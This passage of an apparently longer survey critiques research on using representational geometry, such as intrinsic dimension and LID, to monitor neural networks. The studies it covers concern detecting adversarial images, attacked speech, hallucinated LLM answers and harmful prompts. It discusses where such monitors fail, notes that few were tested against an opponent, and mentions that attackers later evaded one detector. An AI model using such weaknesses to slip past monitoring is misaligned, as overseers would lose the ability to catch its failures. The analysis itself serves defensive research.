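In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for a measurement that warns of generalization failure before anyone understands the mechanism. They take an image classifier's activations from the layer just before the output and group them by class, so all the dog images form one cloud of points and all the cat images another. They describe these clouds by their effective dimension $D$, effective radius $R$ and utility $\Psi$.

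The three measures come from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes. Suppose we project the activations at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The clouds eventually overlap so much that no flat boundary can separate them. Let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of dimensions at which separation still succeeds at least half the time. For $P$ classes,

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}.$$

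Effective dimension roughly counts the directions in which a class varies, giving more weight to the points that matter most for the boundary. Effective radius is the size of that variation relative to the class's centre. Utility lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a model compresses a class without making it easier to separate. According to the formula, lowering $D$ makes the training classes easier to separate, so a model with a low $D$ can perform excellently on the original task.

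Chou and colleagues trained models of five architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the learning rate, optimizer, random seed and penalty on large weights. All the models got between 88 and 95 percent of test images right. They then froze each model and trained a new linear classifier on its activations to recognise classes the model had never seen. Models with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences only weakly and inconsistently, whereas lower effective dimension and lower utility consistently accompanied worse transfer. Chou and colleagues suspect that the compressed models relied on a few shortcuts, such as the grass behind a cow, which suffice for the training classes but not for others.

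They then tested the idea on 20 architectures from the public library of PyTorch, a software package for neural networks. Each architecture has an older and a newer set of weights, both trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Their rule was to prefer the weights with higher effective dimension and utility, and to give no verdict unless both gaps exceeded the estimation error. Here are three of the pairs, with accuracies in percent.

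| Architecture and weights | $D$ | $\Psi$ | ImageNet | Car models | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (1.6GF), older | 11.06 | 0.933 | 77.95 | 53.89 | 42.75 |
| RegNet Y (1.6GF), newer | 8.60 | 0.909 | 80.88 | 40.58 | 25.86 |
| Wide ResNet-50, older | 9.19 | 0.914 | 78.47 | 42.34 | 27.64 |
| Wide ResNet-50, newer | 10.59 | 0.925 | 81.60 | 47.50 | 28.03 |
| ViT-H, older | 9.89 | 0.946 | 85.71 | 85.48 | 46.91 |
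| ViT-H, newer | 8.32 | 0.907 | 88.55 | 88.88 | 55.17 |

The newer RegNet weights gain 3 points on ImageNet and lose 17 on aircraft, as expected from the geometry. The rule also correctly selects the newer Wide ResNet weights. It fails on ViT-H, a large vision transformer, where the compressed weights transfer better to most datasets.

The rule made a prediction for 14 pairs, which gives 126 comparisons across nine transfer datasets. It was right in 92 of them, or 73 percent. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37 percent for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure seems to cover all 180 comparisons, including those from the six pairs where the rule made no prediction. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in 40, or 32 percent. Always choosing the older weights, which requires no measurement, would have been right in 85, or 67 percent,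 only seven fewer than the geometric rule. Eight of the 14 pairs belong to the RegNet family, where the rule was right in 58 of 72 comparisons. On the three vision transformers, it was right in 12 of 27.

The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence, but the link with compression disappeared when Chou and colleagues tested the models on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original ten classes. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor on those images. The link also holds only among trained models of similar accuracy, since an untrained network has a very high effective dimension and generalizes badly.

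These results do not provide a monitor as they stand. Each estimate for the public models used 50 labelled images from each of two classes and was averaged over 100 random draws, so it cannot be made from a single new image. A poor result in the transfer tests also means only that the model's activations are a poor basis for a new classifier. The original classifier gives no answers in these tests, whereas a monitor has to catch wrong answers from the model that is running.

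### The same detector can work on one model and fail on another

Janiak and colleagues come closer to monitoring, because they try to predict how well a monitor will work. They fit detectors to the activations of models that classify ImageNet photographs, and test whether the detectors' scores separate ordinary ImageNet images from five collections of unfamiliar ones. In their main comparison of 12 models, a nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 40.1 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for the softmax score, which is the probability the classifier gives its top answer.

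Models differ widely around these averages. In a wider comparison of 21 models, the FPR@95 of the standard Mahalanobis score ranged from 25.3 percent on a large vision transformer to 56.5 percent on a model from the EVA02 family. The nearest-neighbour score was better than softmax on 19 models, but on that EVA02 model its FPR@95 was 55.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for softmax. Classification accuracy was not a reliable guide to FPR@95. The EVA02 model classified 80.2 percent of ImageNet images correctly, while a smaller vision transformer with 78.5 percent accuracy had a Mahalanobis FPR@95 of 35.7 percent.

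Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the normal data that would explain the differences. They computed the average LID of a model's activations, $m$, using 50 neighbours. They also measured how the variance within classes is spread across directions, by sorting the variances from largest to smallest, taking logarithms and fitting a straight line with slope $s$. A steep slope means a few directions hold most of the variation. Across models, the Mahalanobis detectors tended to perform better when the product $m|s|$ was lower.

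Their first explanation is that tight classes can make up for low dimension, and vice versa. This fits the result poorly, since they also associate steep slopes with tight classes, and at a given LID the product favours a shallow slope. A derivation later in the same work explains the result better. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so with a steep slope the score depends heavily on the direction of a deviation. Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.01, and a normal activation lies at distance 1 from its class mean. If a tenth of the squared distance lies along the narrow direction, the squared score is $0.9/1 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.9$. If a fifth does, it is 20.8. With variances of 1 and 0.5, the same two activations score 1.1 and 1.2. A steep slope can therefore spread out the scores of normal inputs, which makes it harder to set a threshold above them.

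A builder could use the product to choose which of several models to monitor with a Mahalanobis score. But the product has only one value per model, so the Mahalanobis score still has to flag individual inputs.

### Is low dimension a good sign?

Chou and colleagues associate low dimension with failure, but older work associates it with success. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues in which image classifiers with a lower last-layer dimension had higher test accuracy. The pattern did not hold when the training labels were noisy. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022) that common ways of preventing overfitting all lowered the last layer's dimension.

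The dimension can also fall as a single model learns. *Less is More* (2025) describes small language models trained to add numbers modulo 197. They quickly memorised their training examples, and much later some of them began to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The average local dimension on the training data dropped at about the time accuracy on new examples began to rise, and it stayed mostly flat in runs where the model never learned to solve new examples. In a model trained to recognise emotions in dialogue, the average fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first pass over the data, then rose slowly to about 8 as the model overfitted.

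Evidence from within a training run needs some caution because many things change together during training. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, linked each activation to its neighbours within its class and measured the complexity of the resulting graph. Across saved versions of one model, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on shifted images. The length of the activation vectors had a slightly stronger correlation, −0.91. The version with the lowest complexity was the best, but it was also the last, so always keeping the last version would have given the same result. Choosing by the graph's curvature, another geometric measure, gave a version with 71 percent accuracy when the best had 90.

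Much of the conflict over sign arises because the studies predict different things. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of one image classifier by their degree of neural collapse, in which the points of each class shrink towards their mean and the class means spread out at equal distances. More collapse went with better detection of unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77) and worse transfer to new classes (correlation −0.60). Tight classes leave empty space in which an unfamiliar image stands out, but the collapse also removes details that a new classifier would need.

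Harun and colleagues turned this into a training method. They add a penalty that pushes nearest neighbours apart in the main part of the model, then attach a further stage whose fixed geometry pulls each class together. They use the spread-out activations for transfer and the collapsed ones for detection.

Compression can go too far even on the original task. Brown and colleagues found that excessive regularization lowered accuracy on new images while the dimension kept falling. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) places the limit at the dimension of the correct outputs for models that predict several numbers at once, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The final step in these models is linear, so it cannot add dimensions. For one simulated robot, the correct outputs spread in about five dimensions and the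 activations in fewer than four, so the model could not reproduce the outputs. Raising the activations' dimension helps when it is below that of the correct outputs, but lowering it can help when it is above and data are scarce or noisy.

The number of classes may play a similar role in classifiers. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, applies one measure to both images and text and gets opposite signs. The measure is the participation ratio of the last layer's activations, pooled over all classes:

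$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It equals 2 when two directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Across 52 ImageNet classifiers its correlation with accuracy was +0.50, or +0.67 after controlling for model size. Across eight language models fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews, it was −0.96.

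Under complete neural collapse, $K$ equally spaced class means span $K-1$ equal directions, so the pooled participation ratio would be $K-1$, which is 1 for the film reviews and 999 for ImageNet. The language models' ratios ranged from 4.43 down to 1.27, with the most accurate model at 1.27, so the models improved as they approached 1 from above. ImageNet classifiers presumably approach 999 from below. Yadav's tests on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 partly support this reading. Keeping only the nine strongest directions of one model's activations lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, but keeping only eight lowered it by 3 points. This reading can't fully explain the results, because one ResNet18 had a ratio of 9.8 and an accuracy of 86.8 percent, while another, trained differently, had a ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4 percent.

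The choice of measure adds to the confusion. Points spread evenly around a circle have a local dimension of 1, since the data near any point run along a line, but their participation ratio is 2. A closed curve that winds through twenty directions can have a local dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 20. Pooling the classes matters as well, since Chou and colleagues measure variation within classes, whereas Yadav's number also includes the distances between classes. The layer matters too, because Ansuini and colleagues found that dimension rises through the early layers and falls in the later ones.

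These differences explain most of the contradictions, but only after the fact. A builder who sees an average LID of 12 in some layer of a new model has no rule for judging whether that is too high or too low. *Less is More* warns that its values are not comparable between architectures, and Hazratian and Zia intend their combined score only for ranking versions from one training run.

### From models to inputs

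A model-level measure has the same value for every input to a given model, so its AUROC for telling good inputs from bad is exactly 0.5. To build a monitor, one has to replace the measure with a score that varies between inputs, such as LID, and assume that a relationship found across models also holds across inputs. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy, and a small example shows how wrong the assumption can be.

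Suppose three models each process 100 inputs. Model A has an average LID of 10 and makes 10 errors, model B has an average of 15 and makes 30, and model C has an average of 20 and makes 50. Average LID and error rate are perfectly correlated across the models. Suppose also that, in each model, half of the inputs have an LID one below the average and half one above. These figures don't determine which inputs each model gets wrong.

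| Where the errors fall within each model | AUROC in A | AUROC in B | AUROC in C | AUROC with all inputs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All among the inputs with higher LID | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Evenly between higher and lower | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| All among the inputs with lower LID | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The averages, the error rates and the correlation between them are the same in every row. Yet LID is a useful monitor in the top row, no better than chance in the middle row, and flags the wrong inputs in the bottom row. Studying a thousand models instead of three would not help, because model averages don't show which inputs a model gets wrong.

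The last column shows how pooling the outputs of all three models before computing the AUROC can inflate it. The pooled AUROC is 0.71 for a score that is no better than chance within each model, and 0.59 for one that is worse than chance. It is inflated because the score helps identify which outputs came from model C, but whoever runs the monitor already knows which model they are running. Pooling easy and hard tasks for a single model can have the same effect.

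Janiak and colleagues found a relation across models that did not carry over to tuning a single model. They rescaled each model's activations by dividing every vector by its own length raised to a power $\beta$, which changes the vector's length but keeps its direction. Across models, a lower $m|s|$ went with better detection. Within one model, $m|s|$ usually rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased, and their rule picks the $\beta$ at the peak, where the product is highest. This lowered the average FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis score from 37.2 to 35.3 percent. They note that a correlation across models need not determine the best setting within one.

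Some studies compare image collections or classes, which fall between whole models and single inputs. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports that the best accuracy tends to be lower on image collections with higher intrinsic dimension. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds the same pattern among the classes of one collection, CIFAR-100, across several classifiers. A monitor could use this to assign a higher risk of error to images that seem to belong to a difficult class, but it could not tell which of those images the model gets wrong. Hazratian and Zia found that even the link between geometry and accuracy is strong for some classes and weak for others.

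The fine-tuning experiments in *Less is More* suggest that geometry can also reflect what a model has been trained on. Fine-tuning on dialogues about tasks such as travel booking lowered the local dimension of held-out dialogues of the same kind by 1.19 standard deviations. The change was 0.1 or less on Wikipedia text and Reddit comments. But this compares two versions of a model, each measured on 60,000 tokens, and the values for individual tokens varied widely.

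## Detection results when nothing works against the monitor

A monitor's score has to separate good cases from bad ones. Researchers have tested how well scores do this on single images, recordings, answers and prompts, almost always without an opponent trying to keep the score low.

### Doctored images

Ma and colleagues trained classifiers on three collections of small images, then altered test images slightly so that the classifiers misclassified them. For each altered image, they made a copy of the original with random noise as large as the alteration, which a classifier ought to tolerate. Their detector had to pick out the altered images from the clean and noisy ones. It estimated LID at every layer using a random batch of 100 clean images, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) combined the estimates into one score.

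On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.824 for the simplest of five attacks and 0.989 for the one that Ma and colleagues considered the most effective. In their comparison, a detector that combined two older scores reached 0.704 and 0.938 on the same attacks. One score measures how densely normal activations surround the new activation, and the other measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are turned off.

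The detector is based on the hypothesis that an attack, which can change every pixel, pushes an image off the surface on which normal images lie. Ma and colleagues support this by arguing that if most of the attacked image's neighbours came from its original surface, the classifier would probably still recognise it. A successfully attacked image should therefore have neighbours from several surfaces, and together these neighbours spread in more directions than any one surface does.

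The noisy copies complicate this explanation. Random noise also changes every pixel, and almost any random direction leads off the surface of normal images. Yet at the last layer, noisy and clean images had overlapping LID scores, while altered images scored much higher. Leaving the surface is evidently not enough to raise LID there. The network also has to amplify the displacement, which it does with an attack but apparently not with noise. This fits the results from the CIFAR-10 classifier, where LID started to separate altered images only in the fully connected layers near the end, and did so best in the final one.

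That final layer holds the class probabilities, so LID may partly be detecting low confidence. The classifier usually gives one class a probability near 1 for a normal image, so normal activations cluster near the corners of the probability space. An attack that stops just past the boundary between two classes lands between corners, where LID may rise simply because the classifier is undecided. Ma and colleagues did not compare LID with plain confidence. But low confidence can't be the whole explanation, because LID also detected, with an AUROC of 0.998, an attack that keeps changing the image after it has crossed the boundary. That attack tends to leave the network more confident than a normal image does.

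The detector learned from labelled examples of each attack, which a monitor for unknown failures would not have. When Ma and colleagues trained it only on the simplest attack, its AUROC on the other four was still between 0.823 and 0.933. The uncertainty score, trained the same way, had an AUROC of only 0.027 on the attack that keeps pushing, so it ranked nearly every altered image as safer than the normal ones.

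The biggest gap in this evidence is that, before the experiment, Ma and colleagues removed every test image the classifier already got wrong, which was about 15 percent of the test images for CIFAR-10. The results therefore show that deliberate alterations can be detected from LID, but not that the ordinary errors a monitor would meet in use can be, such as mistaking a blurry photograph of a cat for a dog. Ma and colleagues also ran the attacks at their default settings and describe the results as preliminary.

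### Noise and attacks in speech

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. Both have 12 layers and learned from recordings without transcripts. A further component turns their activations into text. The researchers took 918 short recordings of people reading aloud and disturbed each one in five ways. Three were ordinary interference: white noise, crowd babble, and a second speaker talking over the first. The other two were attacks, one aimed at the last layer's activations and one at the transcript.

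The disturbances were compared at five levels of loudness relative to the speech. At 0 decibels the disturbance has as much energy as the speech, at 20 its amplitude is a tenth of the speech's, and at 40 a hundredth. The table gives the average rise in LID for WavLM and the rise in word error rate in percentage points. The error rate on clean speech was 4 percent.

| Disturbance | LID rise, 0 dB | Extra word errors, 0 dB | LID rise, 20 dB | Extra word errors, 20 dB |
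|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the last layer | 16.0 | 94 | 6.7 | 47 |
| Attack on the transcript | 10.5 | 84 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Second speaker | 4.6 | 100 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Babble | 3.5 | 72 | 0.9 | 1 |
| White noise | 1.7 | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |

Within each row, a larger rise in LID goes with more errors, but this doesn't hold across rows. A second speaker at full volume raises LID by 4.6 and completely ruins the transcript, while the attack on the last layer raises it by 6.7 and does half as much damage. A threshold of 5 would detect that attack but miss the second speaker. In wav2vec 2.0, loud babble raised LID by 7.5, more than the 6.2 from the attack on the transcript.

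White noise looks harmless partly because it was quieter. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues scaled babble and the second speaker to the target level, but gave white noise a fixed strength and reduced it only where it exceeded the target. Its effects at 0 and 10 decibels are almost the same, which suggests that it rarely got loud enough to reach either level. Some of the error figures are also doubtful. For the three harmless disturbances, the rise in word errors is identical to two decimals in both models at all five levels. Two different recognisers are unlikely to match that closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

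To test whether LID can be used to distinguish attacks from harmless disturbances, the researchers computed one LID value per layer for every recording and trained a logistic regression on the 12 values. They kept all versions of a recording in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier was not tested on sentences it had been trained on. The AUROC for both attacks and both models was 1.00 at 0 decibels, the loudest level, and between 0.78 and 0.98 at 40 decibels, the quietest. FPR@95 rose from zero to between 11 and 69 percent over the same range.

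These are good results for telling deliberate disturbances from accidental ones, but a monitor for unreliable behaviour has to detect bad output, whatever caused it. This test treats a second speaker at full volume as a case to let through, although the transcript is useless. It also treats every attack as a case to catch, although at 30 decibels only 4 percent of the transcript attacks on WavLM did serious damage. The classifier still separated these attacks as a group with an AUROC of 0.92. A classifier trained on the same 12 values to predict bad transcripts would have been closer to the monitor needed.

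The reported difference between the two models also seems to come from a mistake. The attack on the last layer appears easier to detect than the transcript attack in WavLM and harder in wav2vec 2.0. But the detection results list a 78 percent success rate for the transcript attack on wav2vec 2.0 at 20 decibels, and an attack counts as successful only if it raises the error rate by at least 20 points. The average rise would then be about 15 points or more, while the table of word errors gives 5. The figures fit if the labels of the two attacks on wav2vec 2.0 were swapped, in which case the attack on the last layer is easier to detect in both models.

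Two choices make detection easier in this setting than in real use. First, each combination of model, attack and loudness has its own classifier, but in real use the loudness of the next disturbance is unknown. Second, the LID estimates in the table compare disturbed speech with other speech under the same disturbance. A monitor would have only clean speech for comparison, so its estimates could be quite different.

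Attacks stood out most in the early layers of the speech models, but the signal appeared only near the end of the image classifier. Someone building a monitor therefore can't assume that a layer that works well in one kind of model will work in another.

### Wrong answers from language models

A language model's wrong answer involves no tampering, so the argument about leaving the surface has to change. Yin and colleagues propose that human text is well structured and has a low LID, while a wrong answer mixes the human prompt with text the model made up. They tested this by giving the model the first half of a correct answer and letting it write the rest. When asked who starred in the Flint films, the model continued "James" with "Garner" instead of "Coburn". The LID at the last token was 7.0, higher than for either the correct answer or the wrong answer the model had written entirely by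 itself.

This explanation has a flaw, because the model's correct answers also follow a human prompt. If mixing human and model text raised LID by itself, right and wrong answers would both have a high LID. Yin and colleagues also show that LID is lower for correct answers throughout the text, but in that comparison the wrong answers were written by the model and the correct ones by people, so the two groups differ in who wrote them as well as in whether they are correct.

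The main experiment avoids this problem because the model wrote all the answers. Yin and colleagues used two sizes of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, to generate 2,000 answers for each of four question sets. The neighbours for each LID estimate came from the other answers in the same set, both right and wrong, so a high score means that an answer is unusual compared with the model's other answers to those questions, rather than with the correct ones alone.

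The strongest competitor was semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. LID had an average AUROC of 0.746 on the smaller model and 0.764 on the larger one, compared with 0.694 and 0.736 for semantic entropy. LID also has the practical advantage of needing only one answer instead of ten.

The lead depends partly on the prompt. Those averages come from prompts without examples. When Yin and colleagues put five solved examples before the question, the lead on the smaller model shrank to 0.010 on TriviaQA and to 0.001 on HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact. On HotpotQA with the larger model, semantic entropy scored higher, 0.781 to 0.769.

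The LID score did much worse in a retest on newer models. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) computed the score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using Yin and colleagues' layer rule. Three of the retest's five question sets also appear in the original experiment.

| Question set | Llama-2-7B, original study | Llama-3.1-8B, retest | Mistral-7B, retest |
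|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.506 | 0.527 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.517 | 0.552 |

The averages over all five sets were 0.530 and 0.558, hardly better than guessing. One possible reason is that the Llama model often keeps writing after it has answered. It repeats itself, contradicts itself or drifts off topic until it reaches the 30-token limit, so the last token comes from this extra text. Wang and colleagues therefore cut every answer after its first sentence. For Llama, this raised the score for semantic entropy from 0.531 to 0.749, but the score for LID only from 0.530 to 0.584. Mistral usually stops after one sentence anyway, and its LID score stayed at 0.563.

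How answers are marked may also matter. Yin and colleagues count an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with the reference, which penalises long answers. If the reference is "James Coburn", the answer "The title role was played by James Coburn" contains both words, but only a quarter of its words match. Its overlap score of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5, so it counts as wrong. A score that responds to length could then look like a detector of errors. Wang and colleagues look for an exact match first and ask a language model to judge the rest. However, Yin and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of correctness, so this is only a suspicion.

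The choice of layer is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues found that the layer chosen for LID often performed much worse than the best one, so LID could have done better at another layer of the same model. But finding that layer requires labelled answers, and LID was appealing because it doesn't need them. Whatever the cause, the method does not transfer to these two models unchanged, and anyone building a monitor would have to test it again on each new model.

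LID, a single number computed from neighbour distances, missed most of the information about correctness that a probe could find in the activations at the same token. Wang and colleagues trained the probe, a small neural network, on 9,000 labelled answers per question set to tell right from wrong. On Llama, it had an average AUROC of 0.725 on full answers and 0.875 on answers cut to one sentence. On Mistral, it reached 0.853 and 0.869. They tested LID and the probe separately, so it is unclear from these results whether LID would add anything to a probe that already has the whole activation.

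Geometry did help choose the layer for the probe. Wang and colleagues estimated one intrinsic dimension per layer from all the answers together, using the ratio of each answer's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The dimension typically peaks in the middle layers and often reaches a higher peak near the end. They suggest that the earlier peak reflects meaning and the later one reflects the wording of the next token, and they chose the layer at the earlier peak. Using the layer with the highest dimension instead lowered the probe's average score on full answers from 0.725 to 0.684 for Llama and from 0.853 to 0.807 for Mistral.

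For question answering, choosing the layer by geometry was only slightly better than training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out answers. The two methods' averages were within 0.008 of each other on both models, and the geometric choice took about 10 seconds instead of 30. The gap was wider on summaries, where the geometric choice scored 0.771 on Mistral and the alternative scored 0.712. Cutting the answers made the probe much better but hardly changed the intrinsic dimension at the chosen layers. Right and wrong answers moved apart within a space of about the same dimension, so dimension alone did not show how well a probe could separate them.

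### Distance to another answer

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use a geometric score that needs no neighbours and no reference data. The last step of a language model compares the final activation $z$ with a weight vector $w_c$ for every token $c$ in the vocabulary, adds a constant $b_c$, and so gives each token a value called a logit. The token with the highest logit, $\hat c$, is the most probable one. The space of activations thus falls into regions, one for each winning token, and the score estimates how far $z$ lies from the region of another token:

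$$D(z,c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat c} - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the difference between two logits. If the winning token has a logit of 12, another token has 9, and their weight vectors lie 1.5 apart, the distance is 2. Liu and colleagues divide this distance by the distance of $z$ from a central point, average the result over many alternative tokens, and then average over all tokens of the answer. A short distance means that a small change in $z$ would have made another token win.

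The score was tested on reasoning questions that the model answers in several written steps. With the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and all alternative tokens included, its AUROC was 0.682 on commonsense questions and 0.756 and 0.758 on two sets of mathematical problems. Perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions, reached 0.632, 0.696 and 0.729. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the score's AUROC was between 0.05 and 0.10 higher than perplexity's. Computing the score added less than one millisecond to the 32 milliseconds that the Llama model needs per token.

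One of the mathematical datasets has only 254 questions, so its AUROCs each have a standard error of roughly 0.03, as large as the gap between the method and perplexity on the Llama model. The results agree across several datasets and two models, which is more convincing than any single figure. Liu and colleagues also warn that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

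Unlike LID, this score is close to an ordinary measure of confidence with a geometric correction, because a logit difference of 3 means that the winning token is about 20 times as probable as the other. On the commonsense questions, using only the runner-up gave 0.686, and using the best choice of 1,000 alternatives gave 0.692, so nearly all of the signal was in the gap between the top two tokens. Such a score can find answers about which the model was uncertain, but it would probably miss false answers that the model gave with high confidence.

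Liu and colleagues tried a second score, based on the angle between the activation and the winning token's weight vector, measured from a central point. The AUROC was 0.628 when the centre was the average activation on the commonsense training questions, and 0.661 when it was the point where the model favours no token, which for this model is the origin. Using examples of normal use to set the centre lowered the AUROC, perhaps because one small set of questions is a poor sample of everything the model learned from.

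### Harmful prompts and the trouble with sources

Ganguly and colleagues aim to recognise harmful text without training the monitor on any. They fit it to about 40,000 safe texts, mostly instructions and conversations written for AI assistants, and flag text that falls outside the usual pattern. The monitor reads vectors from separate text encoders, not the activations of the model that will answer, so its results concern the geometry of text in general. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive language from social media, they report an FPR@95 of 2.0 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for the best baseline.

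That baseline is DuoGuard, a small model trained to classify harmful text. Two other systems had lower figures in the paper's own results. PolyGuard, another trained classifier, had 53.2 percent, and Perspective, a commercial service for scoring toxicity, had 51.7 percent. On a collection of online comments, Perspective did slightly better than the new monitor, with 14.1 percent against 17.2 percent.

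The lead on OffensEval is still enormous, but the design of the test may explain much of it. The harmful examples are social media posts, and the safe ones come from the held-out part of the instructions. A monitor could do very well by distinguishing posts from instructions, without detecting offensive language at all. The test includes no harmless posts from the same source, which would show whether the monitor responds to harm. The same problem arises whenever all the good cases come from one dataset and all the bad ones from another, because the monitor may be detecting differences in spelling, length or subject rather than failure.

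The reference set gives another reason to suspect that the monitor mostly detects that a text is a post, rather than that it is offensive. According to the experimental details, a quarter of the safe texts come from a collection of conversations called hh-rlhf. Ganguly and colleagues say elsewhere that the supposedly safe part of this collection contains a lot of toxic material, including lists of profanities. With thousands of these texts as a reference, a monitor that responded to offensive content should rate offensive posts as less unusual, yet the score on those posts is near-perfect.

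Here are results for one version of the monitor on harmful texts that resemble the safe ones to different degrees.

| Harmful texts | Safe texts | AUROC | FPR@95 as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | General instructions | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | General instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| Harmful prompts from XSTest | General instructions | 0.580 | 87.6% |
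| Toxic prompts from OR-Bench | Safe prompts from OR-Bench | 0.934 | 25.2% |

AdvBench and XSTest consist of prompts to an assistant, like the safe texts, but come from other collections. Results vary widely on these two sets. On XSTest the monitor is close to chance, while DuoGuard reaches 0.842. In the last comparison, both the toxic prompts and the harmless prompts that sound risky come from OR-Bench. Ganguly and colleagues fitted the monitor to 3,500 of the harmless ones for this test. Because both sets share a source, the AUROC of 0.934 is good evidence that the monitor detects more than where a prompt came from, even though its error rate is about twelve times that on OffensEval.

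Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as a rate of false alarms, but the 25.17 percent they report on OR-Bench must be the share of toxic prompts that the monitor missed when its threshold let 95 percent of the safe ones through. The test used 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, and 25.17 percent is 151 out of 600 but doesn't match any whole number out of 1,500. If the same code produced the OffensEval results, the 2.0 percent there is the share of offensive posts that the monitor missed at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The AUROC values are the same under either reading.

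Ganguly and colleagues also tried a much harder comparison within hh-rlhf. Each pair in that collection contains a reply that people preferred and one they rejected, and the test counted the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance. This is weak evidence against the monitor, because a rejected reply may differ from the preferred one by a single word and may not be harmful. But it does show that the method works only if harmful texts lie in a different region from safe ones.

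Their best counterexample is a set of harmful requests disguised as ordinary student questions, for instance about chemistry. The monitor still separated these from safe text with an AUROC of 0.98. But the disguise has a style of its own. A fair test would compare these requests with real students' questions in the same style. If the monitor flagged both, it would be responding to the phrasing.

The source can also leak in through the scores, because recall and coverage depend on the other texts in the batch, which set the size of the ball around each new text. When thousands of offensive posts are tested together, each post has similar posts close by. Its ball stays small and contains no safe reference text, so the post looks abnormal. A single post among ordinary requests would have a much larger ball, which might well contain some reference texts.

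An experiment that removed scores one pair at a time suggests that detection depends heavily on comparing a text with the rest of its batch. With all four scores, FPR@95 was between 0.1 and 1.6 percent on four benchmarks. With only recall and coverage, it was at most 4 percent. With only precision and density, which compare a text with the reference set and ignore the rest of the batch, it was between 21 and 35 percent. A monitor that has to judge one prompt at a time would probably have a rate closer to that last range, unless its builders store a realistic batch for comparison.

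Plain neighbour distance did worse still. Ganguly and colleagues adapted a detector called CIDER, which uses the distance to the five nearest safe texts in one encoder. Its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.79 on the six collections of toxic text, but below 0.5 on five of the six collections of attack prompts, and 0.296 on AdvBench. The harmful requests in AdvBench usually lay nearer to safe neighbours than held-out safe texts did. A short, plainly worded request resembles many other requests, whatever it asks for, while a harmless conversation can be long and odd. Harmful prompts need not be unusual, so a monitor that treats unusualness as a sign of harm can rank the dangerous prompts as the safest.

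### Failures that the researchers knew in advance

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what would count as a bad case, and several used that knowledge to tune the score. Ma and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that gave the best average AUROC over their attacks. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues chose theirs by how large and steady the rise in LID was. Liu and colleagues used labelled questions to choose the number of alternative tokens. Such tuning is reasonable, but it weakens one argument for using geometry, which is that a monitor could flag failures nobody had listed. The closest test of this ability used an image detector trained on one attack and tested on four others, which were also small, deliberate changes to images.

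With one exception, the bad cases also involved no attempt to evade the monitor. The people who wrote offensive posts knew nothing of the text encoders, and a language model that names the wrong actor gains nothing from a low LID. Even the attacks on speech were designed only to damage activations or transcripts, not to keep LID low. Only Ma and colleagues tested an attack that took the score into account. It failed in nearly every case, though later attackers did get past their detector.

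## Unusual inputs, wrong answers and wrong rules

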